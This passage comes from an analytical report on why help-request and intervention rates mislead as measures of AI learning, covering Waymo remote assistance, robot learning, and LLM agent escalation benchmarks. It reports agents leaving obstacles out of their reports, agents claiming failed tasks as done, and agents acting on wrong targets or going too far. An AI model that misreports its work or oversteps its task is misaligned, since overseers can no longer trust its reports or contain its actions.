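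The case-mix formula could distinguish the two if Waymo published miles and stops for each kind of driving. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles*, notes that the public reports are highly redacted but give separate monthly miles for waiting for a request, driving to a rider and carrying a rider. The detailed stop records, which show where the car stopped and whether a passenger was aboard, are not public. The commission also requires the car's identification number for each stop but not its software version, so even the full file might not show which version needed help.

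The collision rate gives some evidence about errors. It fell by about 40% while the rate of remote stops stayed flat, so the cars had fewer collisions per mile without asking for more help. This would suggest progress if the driving was equally difficult in both quarters, but the extra empty miles may have been easier. The rate also includes some collisions caused by other drivers and leaves out errors without contact, such as illegally passing a school bus.

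Chance adds little error to the rate of stops. Each quarter has more than 100,000 stops, so if they were independent, the error from chance would be well under 1%, less than the error from rounding the rate to 4.9. Mistakes in the data may matter more. The California Public Utilities Commission's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* page lists several past corrections, including one to Waymo mileage that wrongly included test driving and employee rides. Such an error inflates the miles and makes every rate per mile too low.

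Two quarters are also too few to judge Waymo's statement that requests per mile have fallen "over time". Stops grew at about the same rate as miles from one quarter to the next, but the letter covers a longer period and a wider set of requests, so the public record can't confirm or refute the claim.

### One blackout and 1,593 stops

On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may go. Waymo (2026) reports that at about 5 PM the number of these requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars waited at the intersections, which added to the congestion.

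Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car later continued on its own, and staff retrieved the rest. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) calculates that as many as 64 stops, about one in 25, may have needed a retrieval. A company could therefore give very different impressions depending on whether it reported long stops or retrievals.

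Like the outage at the support desk, the power failure caused a cluster of requests, so a test for a trend should not count each stop separately. The surge also made the shortage of experts a safety problem. The agency describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo blocked its way. City dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times and were mostly left on hold.

Waymo says that it sometimes takes an expert review of the individual stop to tell whether a car needed the help it received. Some of the 1,593 stops may have been ordinary waits in traffic. The sources also differ on the number of rescues, which seem easier to count. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city documented at least four such incidents and expects that its staff did not record others because they had more urgent work.

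Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests, so the next power failure should produce fewer questions. If a person marks the region, one human decision replaces hundreds of answers. This is useful, but it is different from a car learning to recognize a blackout itself.

### What each record can support

| Record | Driving it covers | Are conditions fixed? | Errors made without help | Claim it can support |
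|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement reports | Testing on California's public roads | No, companies choose where to test | Those that a safety driver caught | How often people took over during that year's tests |
| Letters to the senator | No mileage to match the requests | No | None | That a company says its requests fell |
| Waymo's stops, by quarter | Passenger service in California, including empty miles | No, the area, freeway use and empty share changed | Collisions only | How often cars stopped and got help, per mile or per ride |
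| Waymo's blackout filing | 829 cars on one evening, without miles | No | None | That requests can surge when many cars meet the same problem |

None of these figures are broken down by software version. The new Californian rules will make rescues easier to track, because companies must report *immobilizations*, in which a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until someone retrieves or drives it. They must also report how long the car stood there and whether it blocked emergency vehicles. The rules cover both testing and commercial service, so the rate will not change just because a company moves from testing to commercial service. The rules still do not require companies to count all the questions their cars send to remote workers.

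### Robots that learn from interventions

In laboratory experiments, researchers can keep conditions the same by giving every version of a robot the same task, such as fitting a peg into a hole, and putting the objects back in place after each attempt. But how the robot gets help still affects what its intervention rate means.

In ThriftyDAgger, a 2021 method from Hoque and colleagues, the robot hands control to a person when its situation is unfamiliar or when it estimates that it is likely to fail. It then trains on what the person did. The designers choose roughly how often the robot may ask for help, and the method sets its thresholds to match. As with other budget rules, a higher success rate with the same amount of help is the useful evidence of learning.

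*Fleet-DAgger* (2022) extends the idea to many robots that share a few people, with a rule for which robots get help first. The number of people limits how many robots can get help at once. If ten people are always busy, each helping one robot, and the fleet grows from 100 robots to 200, the share of robots receiving help falls from 10% to 5%, regardless of what the robots have learned.

In *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), a person watches the robot and decides when to intervene, taking over when it seems about to fail. These interventions resemble a safety driver's takeovers. The researchers retrain the robot between rounds on the combined record of its actions and the person's. Interventions can become rarer because the robot improves, but also because the person trusts it more or pays less attention.

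In a laboratory, researchers can test whether a robot has learned or people are just intervening less by letting each version work without help, since a dropped peg does no harm. Suppose people intervened in 30 of 100 attempts in the first round and 10 of 100 in the third. If the first-round version succeeds alone in 65 of 100 new attempts and the third-round version in 88, the robot has learned. If both succeed in 65, people are just intervening less. The researchers can also train a copy for the same length of time without interventions and test it on the same task to see whether the interventions taught the robot anything.

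## Help requests from language-model agents and support systems

Researchers can compare language models on identical written tasks, under conditions as fixed as those in a robotics laboratory. Their tests show that how often a system asks for help depends heavily on its model and on the software and instructions around that model. Companies often change all three, so the query rate can move sharply even if the system has learned nothing from its experts.

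### How sure a model has to be before it acts

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight models decide between acting and asking for help. It used records of past human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic and which of two films a viewer preferred.

In each test, the model first predicted the human decision, usually with a hint, such as that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. It then saw its own prediction and chose either to act on it or to pass the decision to a person. Because some hints were much more reliable than others, the tests showed how each model's rate of asking for help changed with its chance of being right. A straight line fitted to each model's results gives its *implicit threshold*, the accuracy at which it asks for help half the time.

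| Family | Model and its threshold | Model and its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B: 56% | 397B: 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano: 91% | mini: 53% |
| Llama | 4 Maverick: 92% | 3.3 70B: above 100% |
| Mistral | Small 24B: 85% | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the line stays above one half even for predictions that are certain to be right. Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one by 25 points, while the larger GPT-5 model is less cautious than the smaller one by 38 points.

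Suppose support software is right 90% of the time on 60% of questions, 70% of the time on another 30%, and 50% of the time on the rest. If it refers a question to staff whenever its chance of being right is below 81%, it refers 40% of questions. If the company switches to an equally accurate model with a threshold of 56%, the software refers only 10%. The query rate falls by three-quarters, but silent errors, where the software answers wrongly without asking, rise from 6 to 15 per 100 questions. Real models don't switch abruptly from asking to acting, so the actual change would probably be smaller.

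DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also withheld the hints, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate by looking for the hint that would have produced the same rate of help requests. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low in one group of loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high in one group of Wikipedia comments. If a company used the model for both tasks and the share of comments grew, the query rate could fall because the model was handling more of the cases on which it was overconfident.

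### Stated costs, reasoning and fine-tuning

If a wrong decision costs four times as much as asking, then under the cost rule a system should ask whenever it is less than 75% likely to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how often two models followed this rule, with and without stated costs and extra reasoning before the answer.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
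| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| The costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it also made the model ask for help less, so it acted too often instead of asking. The figures with reasoning are less certain than the others because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the fee for asking. The model then made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every set of decisions, including the film preferences, which were not in its training data.

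This result depends on the hint. Without it, the model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and made the right choice about 84% of the time across all cost levels. When an error cost four times as much as asking, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. It had learned the arithmetic of the cost rule but not how to judge its own accuracy. A support desk that trained its software this way would have to supply the software's accuracy on each kind of question, perhaps estimated from random checks.

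The tested models are no longer the newest, and every decision had only two options, so the exact thresholds may not apply to current agents. But a company can measure its own model the same way before installing it.

### Noticing that something is missing

Coding agents often receive incomplete instructions, and the missing details may not be written down anywhere. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 programming and database tasks for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* to test whether agents notice such gaps. They left three to five necessary facts in each task missing, vague or contradicted. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of race results without defining "quick".

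The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies a missing fact only if the agent asks about it specifically. Guessing almost never works, since the reference models solved at most 5% of the tasks without the colleague. The table shows results for the database tasks, counting a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Share of its questions that were relevant |
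|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

Assuming each relevant question settled a different fact, GPT-5.3-Codex asked roughly one question per task and Claude Opus 4.6 asked four or five. A manager who counted requests for help would have rated GPT-5.3-Codex the most independent of the four models, although it solved the fewest tasks.

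Most of the missing facts became apparent only after the agent started working. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of them when it could inspect the database, but only about 11% when it could just read the task. A system that makes a single decision about whether to ask, when the task arrives, would therefore miss most of the reasons to ask.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a score of about 80. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77, GPT-6 Astra 65 and GPT-5.3-Codex 4. The score is unlabeled, but for the older GPT models it is close to the share of tasks solved. Some scores may not be comparable with the original results, since Claude Opus 4.6 has a score of 38 in the table but a 24% success rate in the accompanying text.

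An agent can't solve one of these tasks without finding every missing fact, so better results require asking more of the relevant questions. A company that replaced GPT-5.4 with a newer model might see its query rate rise on incomplete instructions, because the new model detects gaps that the old one filled with guesses.

The share of vague instructions that lead to a question is also a poor measure by itself, because an agent that always asked would score 100%. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore also includes complete instructions and measures how often an agent correctly decides whether to ask. Its proposed method asked a question in response to 86% of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 84% of all instructions. Some other methods asked at similar rates but differed considerably in how often they made the right decision.

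Getting an answer doesn't guarantee that the agent understands it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on real software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent first questioned a simulated client, with no limit on the length of the conversation. One copy of the agent then wrote the software, while another answered questions about what the client needed. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions, but only 67% of its programs passed all the tests, the highest pass rate of the nine models.

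The agents in this test had to finish asking questions before they could start writing, so a log of one project would contain a burst of questions and then none. That decline comes entirely from the rules of the test. To see whether an agent needs less help as it gains experience, a company has to compare whole projects, not the beginning and end of one.

### The software and instructions around the model

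A coding agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the program that gives the model tools and standing instructions and carries out its commands. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the harness matters by running HiL-Bench tasks on several commercial agents.

With its standard settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 asked an average of 0.5 questions per attempt and solved 7% of the tasks. The researchers then told it that it had to ask questions, that it would fail if it didn't, and that it should not infer answers from existing code. With these instructions, it asked an average of 4.7 questions and solved 53%. The modified agent also had an extra tool for asking questions, so the instructions may not explain the whole change.

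Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, responded much less to the same kind of instruction. It asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12% of the tasks. It benefited more from a rule against inferring answers from code, which made little difference to Codex. Adding the same instruction to both products could therefore change their query rates by very different amounts.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, which covers tasks such as deleting old files and restarting services. They wrote 32 versions of the instructions for each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly they stated the action and its target and how much damage a mistake could do. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked for clarification in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, an open alternative.

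In OpenCode, the model did not become correspondingly more independent. In about a quarter of runs, it stopped after a plan, an analysis or a trial run, without completing the task or asking a question. These cases would not appear in a log that records only questions, though a person still has to deal with them.

DeepSeek-v4 asked for help in 1.7% of runs. It completed the task safely in 36.8% of runs, more often than any other combination of model and harness, but it also acted on the wrong target or went too far in 46.3%, again the highest rate of any combination. A company that counted only completed tasks and requests for help would probably think this agent was the best one.

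The agents sensibly asked more often when the target was unclear, but the possible damage had almost no effect on whether they acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could affect a shared or live system. Under the cost rule, they should have asked much more often when the possible damage was greater. Ji and colleagues turned off all confirmation steps and used simplified versions of real systems, so these percentages don't predict how often accidents happen at companies.

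Newer models can also leave problems out of their reports. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that these models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. Leaving out an obstacle can make a request log look better than it should, as can reporting failed tasks as done, which the agents in *Experience Rot* did.

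### Questions, interruptions and waived approvals

Records of everyday use cover far more work than these tests, but they mix several kinds of human involvement. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy is useful because it reports three of these kinds separately for Claude Code.

| Event | Who starts it | Anthropic's figures | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Claude | More than twice as common on the most complex tasks as on the simplest | A query |
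| Interruption | The user | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | A safety driver's takeover |
| Automatic approval of every action | The user | About 20% of sessions for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions | Removing a check |

By default, Claude Code needs the user's permission for each action, whether or not Claude is unsure. If users began using automatic approval in 40% of sessions instead of 20%, and all sessions contained the same number of actions, permission requests would fall by a quarter even if Claude was no better at the work.

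Users may have good reasons to change how often an agent asks for permission. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that users approve 93% of permission requests. Perhaps nearly all the proposed actions are fine, or perhaps users have grown tired of the requests and approve them without looking. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell which, but a company could find out by having someone examine a random sample of approved actions.

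Experienced users interrupt Claude more often than new users do, even though they also use automatic approval more. Anthropic suggests that experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong, while new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start, so the figures don't show how a typical user changes.

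The study reports how often Claude asks clarifying questions by task complexity but not by user experience, so it can't show whether Claude asks people fewer questions as they use it more. That comparison would be the most relevant to the claim that requests fall with experience.

Even the questions are not all queries in the strict sense. When Claude stopped on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to collect test results or other diagnostic information in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to request passwords or other access in 12%, and to seek approval in 11%. A password lets Claude continue, but Claude learns nothing from it about the right decision. If a company stored its passwords where Claude could use them, up to 12% of the stops might disappear without Claude having learned anything.

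The most encouraging figures come from Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per Claude session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff were simply letting more errors through. But Claude judged which sessions succeeded, the tasks may have changed, and the figures don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of anything Claude learned from the staff's answers.

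### How the unit of counting changes the rate

On Anthropic's general developer platform, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex ones. But in Claude Code, people interrupted Claude more often and Claude asked more questions as tasks became harder. These findings are compatible, partly because the platform's figures count individual actions. Two human decisions account for 20% of the steps in a 10-step task but 2% in a 100-step task. Agents that take on longer tasks can therefore need less help per action but more per task.

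Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that about 7% of conversations in its automatic review mode lead to at least one interruption. In this mode, a separate program examines the actions that existing rules don't cover. It blocks about 4% of these and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user.

This rate depends on how long conversations are. If each action had a 0.15% chance of causing an interruption, about 7% of 50-action conversations would include an interruption, compared with fewer than 4% of 25-action conversations. Halving the length of conversations would therefore nearly halve the published rate, even though users would face just as many interruptions for the same amount of work. The rate also doesn't cover harmful actions that the reviewing program let through.

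According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure suggests people were still heavily involved, but it doesn't measure how often agents ask for help, because an engineer can steer an agent that never asks.

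A later figure could also differ because engineers or agents divide the work differently. Suppose 88 of 100 changes involve a person, and agents start splitting each of the other 12 into three smaller changes. The share that involves a person falls to 71% (88 of 124), though people do as much as before. A company that wants to measure the trend should report the number of human decisions per task, using tasks that stay the same size, such as user requests.

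### Support desks, content review and medical triage

Outside programming, users can also bring in an expert or give up, and both affect the published rates. The next table separates these events for three common uses.

| Use | Query | Human involvement that is not a query | Where a silent error may come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | The software passes a question to the staff | The customer insists on speaking to a person | A second message about the same problem |
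| Content review | The software sends a post to a moderator | A reader reports a post or its writer appeals | The report or appeal |
| Medical triage | The software refers a patient to a clinician | The patient asks for a second opinion | A later visit, possibly to another hospital |

Suppose that out of 1,000 customers, 200 reach the staff, 700 accept the software's answer and 100 give up. The company then makes the button for contacting staff harder to find. Now 100 reach the staff, 700 accept the software's answer and 200 give up. The share who reach the staff has fallen from 20% to 10%, although the software answers no more questions than before.

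A support desk should count the software's requests for help separately from customers' requests, and include abandoned conversations in the total. It should also check a random sample of the conversations that nobody referred, because a customer who gives up looks much like one who is satisfied. The equivalent check in medicine is to follow up some of the patients whom the software did not refer, including those who went elsewhere for treatment.

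The research on support and screening systems described earlier provides useful evidence on accuracy, but it doesn't track referrals over time. Operators' corrections made Borovkov and colleagues' support model more accurate, but a more accurate model asks for help less often only if its query rule responds to the improvement. The query rate of ARIA, TikTok Pay's screening agent, is an average over a whole test, so it doesn't show whether ARIA asked less often as the test went on. In Deng's fraud simulations, switching from the weaker model to the stronger one would have cut the number of online payments analysts had to review by three quarters, excluding random checks, even if neither model had learned from the analysts.
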